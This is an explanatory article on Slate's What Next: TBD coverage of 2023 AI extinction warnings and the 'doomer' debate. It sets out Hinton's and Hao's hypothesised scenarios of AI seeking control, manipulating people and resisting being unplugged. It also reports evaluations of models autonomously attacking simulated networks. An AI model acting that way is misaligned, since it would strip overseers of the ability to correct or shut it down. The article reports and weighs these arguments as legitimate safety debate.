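# How Slate's What Next: TBD Covered AI Extinction Warnings and the "Doomer" Debate

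## The podcast and the 2023 warnings it covered

*What Next: TBD* is a podcast about technology, power and the future from the online magazine Slate. Its host, the journalist Lizzie O'Leary, usually interviews one guest for about half an hour. In 2023 she and her guests discussed the claim that artificial intelligence could end humanity. Researchers call this danger existential risk, a term that also covers a permanent loss of human control over the future. "Doomer" is an informal and often dismissive name for someone who thinks such a catastrophe may well happen. Many critics of the doomers would rather talk about the present-day harms of AI, such as wrongful arrests, biased hiring and surveillance. O'Leary's main interviews on the dispute were in May with Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and in December with Karen Hao, a journalist who reports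 on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

The show began as a Friday spinoff of *What Next*, Slate's daily news podcast. Slate's *Announcement* of the launch names Lizzie O'Leary as host and gives 25 October as the date of the first episode. It omits the year, but 25 October fell on a Friday in 2019. O'Leary was still the host in June 2026, according to Slate's *What Next* listing on Apple Podcasts, which promised episodes every Friday and Sunday. Her background is in business and general news. Crosscut's *Lizzie O'Leary*, a speaker profile from 2023, lists CNN, Bloomberg News and the programme *Marketplace Weekend*, which she created. Slate advertised a range "from fake news to fake meat", so AI was one topic among several. In the week the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google, O'Leary's live taping at a Seattle festival was about layoffs and profits in the tech industry.

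### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on AI, organised the first of the year's three big warnings, an open letter dated 22 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, that month.

The signers wanted a pause that included every key developer and that outsiders could verify. They first asked the laboratories to pause voluntarily. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the six months, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. Other AI research could continue. The signers also asked for lasting measures, including new regulators, tracking of the largest pools of computing power, watermarks to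 identify synthetic material, and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

The letter called for a pause mainly because laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, whether they should take all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones, whether people should build minds that might replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. The first two questions are about information and work, and the word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter. The first footnote cites both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding text of the doomer position, and a 2021 paper from the other camp, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, on the dangers of large language models. The common description of the letter as purely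 an extinction warning is therefore slightly inaccurate.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March and named Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak in its headline. The researchers who signed matter more for judging the letter. They included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The early list was not fully reliable, because the text leaked before its embargo and pranksters added false names. The Future of Life Institute (2023) said two days later that it had tightened its checks and that the names at the top were genuine. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

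Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google could have ordered a pause, but Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that they did not sign the letter and rejected the idea. Six months later, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), work on advanced AI was still moving ahead quickly, although the argument over the letter had deepened public unease and made it more normal to voice deep fears about AI.

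A milder letter also circulated that spring, signed by nineteen past, present and incoming presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society. They offered what they called a balanced perspective, listing errors, bias, threats to privacy, misuse and job losses alongside benefits in medicine and science, and asked for more research and sensible regulation. They did not mention extinction. One of them, Bart Selman of Cornell, had also signed the pause letter.

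### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, signed neither letter. Modern chatbots build on his decades of work on neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the connections between simulated neurons), for which he shared the 2018 Turing Award. He had been at Google since 2013, and on Monday 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* published his announcement that he was leaving.

Some readers took this as a protest against Google, and Hinton corrected them the same day. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes his explanation that he left to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", a company he thought had "acted very responsibly". He also left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how soon machines might become smarter than people. He had long assumed it would take 30 to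 50 years or more, but Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that his tentative guess was now 5 to 20.

His main near-term fear was fake text, pictures and video that most people could not tell from the real thing. He expected people to use them to sway elections and wars. When CBS asked him in March how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he gave no number and said only that it was "not inconceivable".

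Hinton told CNN that he had not signed the pause letter because he did not think the United States should stop while China carried on. He went further in an interview with Reuters, calling a pause "utterly unrealistic" (quoted in Daniel, 2023, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*). He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into making AI safe.

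### The case for alarm

Hinton explained his reasoning in several interviews that year, and it is probably the clearest version of the case that a general audience heard. It starts from a hardware difference between neural networks and brains. What a neural network has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that fix how strongly each simulated neuron affects the next. Engineers can run 10,000 identical copies of one network, show each copy different data, and share what each copy learns by applying its weight changes to all the others. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so someone who understands quantum mechanics has to teach it slowly, in words. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) reports that Hinton told the BBC it was as if 10,000 people all knew something the moment one of them learned it.

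This part of the argument is solid because it describes how such networks work. It best explains their breadth of knowledge. Hinton acknowledged in the same interview that GPT-4 reasoned less well than a person, and he based his worry about its reasoning on the rate of progress.

The next step in Hinton's argument is about control. He separated two dangers because he thought they had different solutions. One is bad actors, such as a dictator who gives a weapon the goal of killing. The other is that an AI system could seek control even if nobody intended harm. In the fullest of these conversations, with Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker* for WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he used the example of a trip home to the United States. The traveller first has to reach an airport, which becomes a subgoal, a smaller aim that serves the larger one. A useful AI system will also have to form subgoals,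 and getting more control is a subgoal that helps with nearly every goal. Hinton argued that a capable enough system would work this out and might then conclude that it should stop people from interfering.

Rothman asked why anyone could not just unplug an AI system. Hinton's answer to such proposals was that a system much cleverer than its keepers could talk people into pressing the switches for it. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports his remark that someone skilled at manipulation can invade a building in Washington without going there. He also thought that none of this required a machine with an ego. A chess program tries to win because it is built to, without any inner voice saying that it wants to.

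The alignment problem is researchers' term for the task of giving AI systems goals that stay good for people. Hinton claimed in 2023 that nobody knew how to solve it. This limits what legislation can do, because a government could forbid companies to build an AI that might go wrong, but the companies would not know how to comply.

This step is an inference. It is hard to deny that control would be useful for almost any goal, but Hinton was also predicting that a real system would seek control and do so well enough to overcome human resistance. In these interviews, he supported that prediction with analogies and no experiments. Other people who shared his alarm relied on it less. David Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helped with the extinction statement later that month, told O'Brien that AI systems could threaten humanity without being self-aware or setting their own goals.

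Hinton thought it might well be rational to stop developing AI, but that competition would prevent it. In his view, Google could not hold back while Microsoft pressed on, and no country would give up the military advantage or the medical benefits on its own. The pause letter's signers disagreed, pointing out that societies had already held back from human cloning and from altering the human germline. Neither side settled the point in 2023, though the failure of the pause fits Hinton's account better. He did see some hope in the fact that a machine takeover would be bad for every country, which gave them all a motive to cooperate in preventing it. That hope is in tension with his pessimism about competition. He told Rothman "I have no advice" and offered no plan for getting competing countries to cooperate.

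By 2025 Hinton was as worried as before but more willing to back specific remedies. The Decoder reported that he signed a statement that autumn against the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. In the Future of Life Institute's wording, the statement calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. In an interview for TMTPost's 2025 article *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he argued that the safest course is to design such systems to care about humans.

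### The extinction statement

The third warning came out on 30 May 2023, and this time Hinton signed. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement by that day, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of the leading laboratories, who had not signed the pause letter: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Russell signed both. No Meta leaders signed the statement, and Time noted that the company's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had already dismissed the idea of extinction risk from AI.

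Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told O'Brien that he had kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about which dangers were most likely, or about what to do, could all sign it. He also thought many researchers were privately worried and needed an occasion to "come out of the closet". The preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk* states this aim more formally, as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously.

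A signature on the statement is good evidence that the signer ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the statement is so short that signing it doesn't show how probable the signer thought extinction was or how it would come about. Signing also doesn't commit anyone to slowing down, so Altman could sign in May after declining to pause in March without contradicting himself.

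Goudarzi asked why companies with such grave fears kept releasing and improving the technology. Bender, whose paper the pause letter had cited, said the "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Hendrycks answered at least part of this criticism, saying that nobody was claiming ChatGPT or GPT-4 threatened human existence and that catastrophes had to be dealt with before they happened. He wrote on Twitter that present-day harms also deserved attention and that societies could manage several risks at once.

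### The warnings and the episodes

Whittaker's interview, in which she criticised Hinton, aired 11 days after his announcement and 18 days before the extinction statement, so she could not have been responding to the statement. Only the two later episodes could have discussed it. Hao described the two camps inside OpenAI in December, six months after the statement.

| Date in 2023 | Warning | Episode of *What Next: TBD* |
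|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter; the press reports it on 29 March | |
| 1 May | Hinton announces his departure from Google | |
| 12 May | | Interview with Meredith Whittaker |
| 30 May | Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | |
| 28 July | | Summer episode on AI |
| 1 December | | Interview with Karen Hao |

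## Meredith Whittaker's case against the extinction warnings

The host opened the 12 May 2023 episode with Hinton's media tour and the pause letter, presenting both as public hand-wringing. Most of the 29 minutes went to Meredith Whittaker, who thought the public was worrying about the wrong thing. Slate's *Who's Afraid of A.I.?* (2023) is subtitled "Real harm from A.I. doesn't have to look like Skynet—it's already happening." Skynet is the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

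O'Leary hosts *What Next: TBD*, but Emily Peck probably conducted this interview. An automated summary of the December repeat, *What Next TBD* (2023), names Peck as host. It also misspells Hinton's first name as "Jeffrey", which suggests that the software worked from the audio, where hosts usually introduce themselves. Slate's notes for this episode name only the guest, but Slate credits Peck with at least one other episode, on chatbots. The questions are therefore poor evidence of what O'Leary thought.

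Whittaker worked at Google, where she organised employees against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for American military drones. She left in 2019. Time's *Meredith Whittaker* reports that she accused the company of retaliating against her and making her give up her work on AI ethics, which Google denied. She also co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University and advised Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, on how corporate concentration contributes to AI harms. In 2022 she became president of the Signal Foundation. Signal's appeal depends on not harvesting its users' data, so her criticism of AI aligns with the organisation's interests.

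### Surveillance, power and privilege

Slate also published an edited text of the interview as "A.I. Doom Narratives Are Hiding What We Should Be Most Afraid Of". Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* reproduces long passages from it that contain a four-step argument.

Whittaker began by describing AI as statistical systems that make predictions from large amounts of data, which the big companies gathered through surveillance or something close to it. She said companies then claim that these systems are intelligent, or fit to make decisions that shape people's lives, even though the data is "often very flimsy".

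This fits advertising and facial recognition well, but chatbots less so, because they learn from a wider mixture of sources. According to the news site Context, these include Wikipedia, patent databases and discussion forums for *World of Warcraft* players. People wrote much of that material in public, though few agreed to let companies train on it. Later in 2023, Whittaker extended the point from training AI systems to using them. *AI = surveillance* reproduces her example of a camera with emotion-recognition software, which creates data about a passer-by's mood or character, "right or wrong", for employers, governments and border guards.

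Her definition leaves open how capable such systems could become. Hinton was also talking about networks that learn from data, and he thought they might overtake people.

The second step in Whittaker's argument is that control rests with a few corporations, which hold detailed files on billions of people and increasingly run the infrastructure that other institutions depend on. She saw very little transparency and almost no accountability in this. But she did not think it was inevitable, because the people responsible can be identified: "We know who the actors are, we know where they live."

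Whittaker argued that AI systems already hurt people who have little power, including low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. She concluded that the extinction warnings imply a risk becomes big enough to care about only when it reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world", so society waits while the harm to everyone else continues.

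The pause letter asked for new regulators and legal liability, and the people giving the warnings did not ask anyone to wait. Extinction would also kill the people on Whittaker's list, so those giving the warnings did not fear it only on behalf of the privileged. The last step of her argument is more persuasive as a complaint about who gets heard. Researchers had spent years documenting harm to people with little power, and Hinton got more attention within a week than they had.

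### Her answer to Hinton

Whittaker made that complaint directly in *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, a Fast Company interview from the week Hinton resigned. She called his media appearances a "redemption tour" and said he had not supported colleagues who took risks earlier. One was Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired in 2020 after she refused to withdraw a paper on AI's harms to marginalised people. Whittaker did not see Hinton at her own rallies either. Hinton did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

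Whittaker was stunned that Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his. She took him to mean that present harms did not threaten his existence, but a superintelligent machine might stop men like him from being the most powerful entities in the world.

Hinton used "existential" to mean a threat to the human species, while Whittaker used it to mean a threat to the lives of particular people. A biased hiring system is not an existential risk in Hinton's sense, but it may deserve attention first because it is already doing harm. Whittaker's guess about Hinton's motives has no bearing on whether he was right.

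The interviewer then asked whether people should worry that AI would come to life and wipe out humanity. Whittaker replied that she saw no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness". Hinton's argument, however, required only a capable system for which control would be useful, whether or not it was conscious.

Whittaker's better argument was that AI is physically vulnerable. People can still unplug the servers, and data centres can flood or run out of cooling water. Hinton replied that a clever system would persuade people not to unplug it. Neither his claim nor her confidence that people could shut it down had been tested.

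Whittaker also attributed the fear to how people react to chatbots. She said that people fall into "a kind of trance" when a chatbot seems to listen and respond, and that talk of danger then spreads as it does when children tell ghost stories. That may explain why people overrate today's chatbots. It explains Hinton's fear less convincingly, because he gave technical reasons for changing his mind.

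Whittaker and Hinton agreed more than the tone of the interview suggests. Both believed that commercial competition was driving AI development. Whittaker mainly objected that talk of a machine takeover distracts people from the "handful of corporations" that decide what AI does and whom it serves. Anyone who accepts Hinton's account of competition also has a reason to care about those corporations.

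### Why the writers' strike

Slate's unsigned description of the episode placed the fight for the future "on the lines of the Writer's Guild strike". The Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, had gone on strike at the start of May, and the show had covered the dispute a week earlier in *What the Writers' Strike Is Really About*. The writers wanted to get ahead of AI, but they also wanted new pay structures for the streaming era.

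They had grounds for concern. Halpern (2023) wrote in *The New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had cheerfully predicted in March that chatbots would help write film scripts and rewrite scenes viewers disliked.

*Writers, room* (Taylor, 2024) quotes Whittaker explaining more fully why the strike mattered. She argued that executives can hold down wages, discourage unions or worsen conditions by telling a believable story that AI will replace their workers, even if the software does not write well. She therefore saw the strike as a dispute over who decides where AI fits into a job. The writers wanted a share in that decision.

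The strike was also an example of the kind of remedy she favoured. She told Fast Company that employees have power because companies cannot function if their workers collectively refuse to work. She also wanted legislation, and told Context in June that privacy laws could deprive AI developers of raw material by limiting the data companies collect. She was wary of rules that the industry had helped to write, and thought meaningful regulation would come from demands by "the people who are most at risk of harm".

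The strike ended in September 2023 with a contract that restricted how studios could use AI. But a screenwriters' union can bargain only over its members' workplaces. It has no say over which systems OpenAI trains, the issue that worried Hinton and the pause letter's signers.

Whittaker's own history at Google is more relevant to their problem. According to Time, the company gave in to its employees' demands over its military work. In that case, staff made a leading AI company drop profitable work, although giving up one contract is much easier than giving up the whole AI race.

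### Three claims that need separate evidence

At various times in May and June 2023, Whittaker claimed that present harms are real, that the extinction warnings draw attention away from them, and that the warnings are unfounded. Critics of the warnings often conflate these three claims.

The evidence for present harms is strong. Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had documented racial bias in facial recognition more than five years earlier. Context also cites a report by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American research and advocacy group, which lists abusive working conditions for data labellers in Kenya, the environmental cost of computing, and AI-generated propaganda.

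None of this shows that the extinction warnings are wrong, since they could distract people and still be correct. A hurricane forecast can be accurate even if it pushes a hospital scandal off the front page.

On Slate, Whittaker mostly left aside whether the warnings were true and called the focus on the long term her "core concern". She went further in a speech in Berlin on 5 June. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, reports that she saw no evidence that AI was close to "malevolent superintelligence" and added "or ever will be". Few of the people she was criticising, who included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, would have disputed the first claim. A lack of evidence in 2023 could not establish the second, which covers every future system.

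People can also reject the warnings without sharing Whittaker's politics. The investor Marc Andreessen called the extinction camp's position "non-scientific" in the same week. Meyer notes that Andreessen also shared some critics' suspicion that regulation would protect the big AI companies from competitors. Yet he concluded that everyone should build AI as quickly as possible. He and Whittaker differ over corporate power and present harms, and she could make her case on those subjects without settling the question of extinction.

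Stewart Baker, who hosts Lawfare's technology law show *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, debated the warnings in June 2023 with Mark MacCarthy, who dismissed them as a sci-fi distraction from copyright, privacy, fraud and competition. In the podcast's notes, Baker wrote that he was "utterly flummoxed" by people on the left who would not discuss existential threats until lawmakers had dealt with more immediate proposals. He doubted that MacCarthy's issues needed any new AI laws, since copyright owners were already suing and regulators were ready to pursue fraud and monopolies.

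Baker was right that people don't have to solve one problem before working on another. But he also called privacy harms "still speculative", although a later item in the same episode covered Amazon settling a federal claim over children's privacy. He mostly reversed MacCarthy's priorities instead of combining them.

Others have tried to combine them. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, argues that AI doom mostly takes familiar worries one step further, and that the two camps should work together to persuade everyone else that things might go badly. A House of Lords committee was more sceptical. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

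### Whether the warnings distract people

The claim about distraction is the easiest of the three to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 3,000 for each of the first two experiments and 4,800 for the third. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and everyone else was American.

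One group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential risk. Another read about immediate risks, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Depending on the study, participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various dangers, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

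If the warnings distract people, those who read about existential risk should have become less concerned about immediate harms. The table shows how readers' ratings of those harms changed in Hoes and Gilardi's study. The figures in brackets are p-values adjusted for the number of tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain the change.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
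|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of these changes, an increase in concern, is clearly distinguishable from chance. The only result that supports the distraction claim is the drop in perceived impact in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not appear in the larger third study. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants in the third study still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

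The experiments are good evidence against a large effect on individual readers, though a small one remains possible. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post about the result, goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

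The study is also a limited test of Whittaker's version of the claim. Participants read five headlines once, whereas she was complaining about weeks of press coverage. The immediate harms the researchers highlight include bias, misinformation and job losses, but Whittaker worried chiefly that people would overlook corporate control of AI. Someone can remain worried about bias without thinking about who owns the data centres.

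In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a later study of campaigning, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that public concern rises when the message is about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public engagement. This supports Whittaker's focus on nearby harms but is harder to reconcile with her complaint about distraction, since warnings that do not hold people's attention are less likely to crowd out other concerns.

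### Lawmakers and funders

Surveys of the public cannot measure what happens inside governments and foundations. A survey participant can give every danger a high score without having to choose between them. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so extra effort on extinction may mean less for something else, even if voters care about both. Companies can also influence which dangers officials hear about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the evidence, treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

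The argument that institutions have been distracted relies mainly on examples. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* cites American reporting rules for the largest models and a British taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, with a mandate centred on extreme risks. It concludes that political energy "clusters around future, speculative systems". These examples show that governments added work on extreme risks, but not that they dropped other work to do it. Noema also acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms. In April 2023, while the pause letter was still in the news, American federal agencies announced that they would police bias in automated systems.

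The accusation was still being made in November 2026, when *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argued that catastrophic narratives obscure conflicts over energy, water, labour and surveillance. It suggests this happens because people fix on the most visible sign of a problem and lose sight of the institutions that produced it. To test whether this is true of governments and funders, researchers would need to compare grants, staffing and legislative time before and after the warnings of 2023, and estimate where those resources would otherwise have gone.

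## Karen Hao on OpenAI and the two camps of AI risk

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and agreed four days later to rehire him. *What Next: TBD* covered the dispute on 1 December. This time the host was certainly Lizzie O'Leary, who introduces herself on the recording. The unsigned description on the page for Slate's *A Moral War for A.I.* raises the question of how far Altman's push for AI is "a cause for concern".

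The guest, Karen Hao, had covered AI for *MIT Technology Review* and the *Wall Street Journal* and was writing a book about OpenAI. She had just reported on the dismissal for *The Atlantic*, using interviews with ten current and former employees. She also discussed it that week with Hendrix (2023) in *The Saga at OpenAI*, which covers the company's history in more detail.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

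OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit because its founders thought the profit motive should not steer AI development. They then chose a very expensive kind of research and could not raise enough money for it. Hao told Hendrix that they solved this by creating a company with capped profits and placing it under the nonprofit. The company could take money from investors, including $13 billion from Microsoft, while the nonprofit's board kept authority over the whole organisation. The directors could dismiss the chief executive if they believed he was leading OpenAI away from its mission of benefiting everyone.

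Nguyen, in a Harvard law journal, lists six OpenAI directors in November 2023: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to Hao, the board never told employees what that meant.

Hao recounted in Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI* that hundreds of employees revolted. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new research team, and for a time it seemed that nearly all of OpenAI's staff might follow them. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's data centres. So although the directors had the legal power to remove Altman, they had little chance of keeping the organisation together without him.

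In Podchaser's transcript of the episode, Hao argues that the board "kind of did its job" when it removed Altman, because removing a chief executive in these circumstances was "exactly what it was set up to do". Altman had helped to design the legal structure that allowed this. But Hao thinks people were right to criticise how the board removed him.

After Altman's return, a new board of three men took over. O'Leary asked whether it troubled Hao that they were all men. Hao was more troubled that there were only three, and thought that adding one woman might have given "a false sense of representation". Altman had given up his own seat, but Hao guessed that he now had more power, because he probably wouldn't have accepted directors he didn't expect to win over. She admitted that she had also thought the previous board members were his allies. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that Altman was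 rejoining the board and that three women were joining as new directors.

### The split inside OpenAI

O'Leary called the two camps within OpenAI "techno optimists" and "AI doomers". Hao had told Hendrix that they formed because people joined the company for different reasons. Some wanted to build products. Others trusted the nonprofit to stop the commercial side if it ever became dangerous, and many of these feared existential risk.

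ChatGPT's release in November 2022 widened the divide between the two camps. The commercial camp, which included Altman and Brockman, took its success as proof that OpenAI should launch more products. The other camp saw 100 million people using the system in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and concluded that the company should slow down. Sutskever increasingly believed superintelligence would arrive soon and sided with those who feared it.

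OpenAI's doomers feared advanced AI but were still building it. Their dispute with the people Hao later called "boomers" was over how to develop it, and neither side wanted OpenAI to stop. In a 2025 interview with Big Think, Hao traced the conflict to GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first withheld. She said the doomers had wanted to advance quickly but release nothing, to give themselves time to make the model safe. The boomers resented the criticism that followed.

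### Her explanation of existential risk

The second split Hao discussed is across the whole field, between people who fear extinction and people who work on present-day harms. O'Leary asked her to explain both sets of fears to someone outside Silicon Valley.

Hao began with existential risk, supposing that these systems really are intelligent. They would then have the advantage over people that Hinton had described that spring, because a digital system can learn from its data within months and instantly pass on what it has learned.

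If that is true, she continued, developers could quickly create a superintelligence that could outsmart people as well as outperform them, and might start to manipulate them. Eventually it might take on "a life of its own", with the objective of keeping itself in existence, and would destroy humans if they got in the way.

Hao's summary is fair for a general audience, but its last step assumes more than it needs to. In her version, survival is the system's main objective, and a listener may wonder why anyone would build such a system. Hinton's version assumes only that the system has an ordinary goal and seeks control as a subgoal. Hao's wording therefore makes the fear sound more far-fetched than it is as its better advocates present it.

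Hao called the scenario "extremely hypothetical" and questioned three of its assumptions. She said that scientists do not agree on what intelligence is, and that it is uncertain whether developers are succeeding in creating it. She also doubted whether a digital system could act in the physical world, since people can do dangerous things partly because they have bodies and can move around.

The first two doubts are less damaging to the argument than they seem. A system that beats people at planning, persuasion and computer programming could be dangerous whether or not anyone calls it intelligent, and researchers can measure how well it does those things. The third doubt challenges the argument more directly and is easier to test.

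### The case for present-day harms

People in the other camp, Hao explained, see no need to discuss what intelligence is and would rather look at existing systems and how they fail. She cited self-driving cars that have killed pedestrians, facial recognition that has played a part in the wrongful arrest of Black men in the United States, and some hiring algorithms that have learned not to hire women. The algorithms did this because it was the best way to maximise certain traits, which were not necessarily the traits society should want.

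According to Hao, those who fear extinction argue that people have to look beyond today's systems, and that any such projection is bound to be hypothetical. Their opponents reply that solving today's problems would "naturally" produce better AI later, and that people who only speculate about the future miss how AI actually affects society.

Both answers are incomplete. Every forecast is hypothetical, but some have much better support than others, so the first answer does not excuse the existential-risk camp from providing evidence. The second answer depends on today's remedies still working on much more capable systems. Some probably would, such as independent testing before release and legal liability for harm, but others would not. For example, correcting a biased hiring tool teaches an engineer little about how to control a system that can deceive its testers.

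Hao presented both positions, but her own main concern was secrecy. Companies do not reveal how their systems work, partly for competitive reasons and, in OpenAI's case, partly because it considers disclosure dangerous. As a result, people cannot tell whose AI their doctor, teacher or lawyer is using, how far to trust a result, or whom to challenge when it is wrong. Regulators also cannot write sensible rules for particular uses. She advised listeners to start by questioning their children's schools and their local governments. Greater openness would help both camps, since outsiders cannot check for bias or dangerous abilities in a system they know nothing about.

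By 2025 Hao had taken a firmer side, telling Big Think that the doomer position of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was "not based on any scientific evidence" and drew attention away from AI's costs to the environment, public health and the economy. But her reporting had changed her mind about the doomers' motives. She had thought their story was just rhetoric that helped companies consolidate power, but then she met people whose voices trembled as they described how AI could kill their families.

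### What AI can do without a body

Later tests bear on Hao's third doubt. Much of the physical world runs on computers, so a system that can break into them may not need a body. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to attack.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also beat a test range that simulates an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. That last result is the most relevant to Hao's question because industrial control systems operate physical machinery, although the machinery in the test was also simulated.

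A much harder range followed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models started on a machine that was connected to the network but had no login details for it. They had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

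| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The two successful models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. Such work is hard to describe without the word "intelligent", however scientists eventually define it.

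*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the Windows protections, and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. However, AISI thought larger budgets or a human guide could improve the models' performance. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none in the top "Elite" category.

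Hao's doubt about bodies was reasonable in 2023 but is a weak objection now, because an AI system can do serious damage through a network connection alone. The rest of the extinction scenario needs other evidence. AISI chose the target and told the models to attack it, so the test could not show whether a model would seek control or try to preserve itself on its own initiative. The network had no real users, so the models had nobody to manipulate. An intruder that controls one company's computers is still very far from being able to kill everyone or resist a determined effort to shut it down.

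### Why the board dismissed Altman

Hao praised the board for doing its job, although she had told Hendrix that she had "absolutely no idea" why it had acted. Her judgement would be right if the directors had been protecting the mission, but much less convincing if they had simply fallen out with Altman.

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate Altman's removal. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the cause was a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that the old board had acted within its discretion but had rushed, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". A committee of the new board issued the summary, in an announcement that also expressed full confidence in Altman.

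In May 2024, Toner said that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes (Fox Business, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*). She also accused him of lying to other directors to get her off the board after she published a paper (Fortune, 2024).

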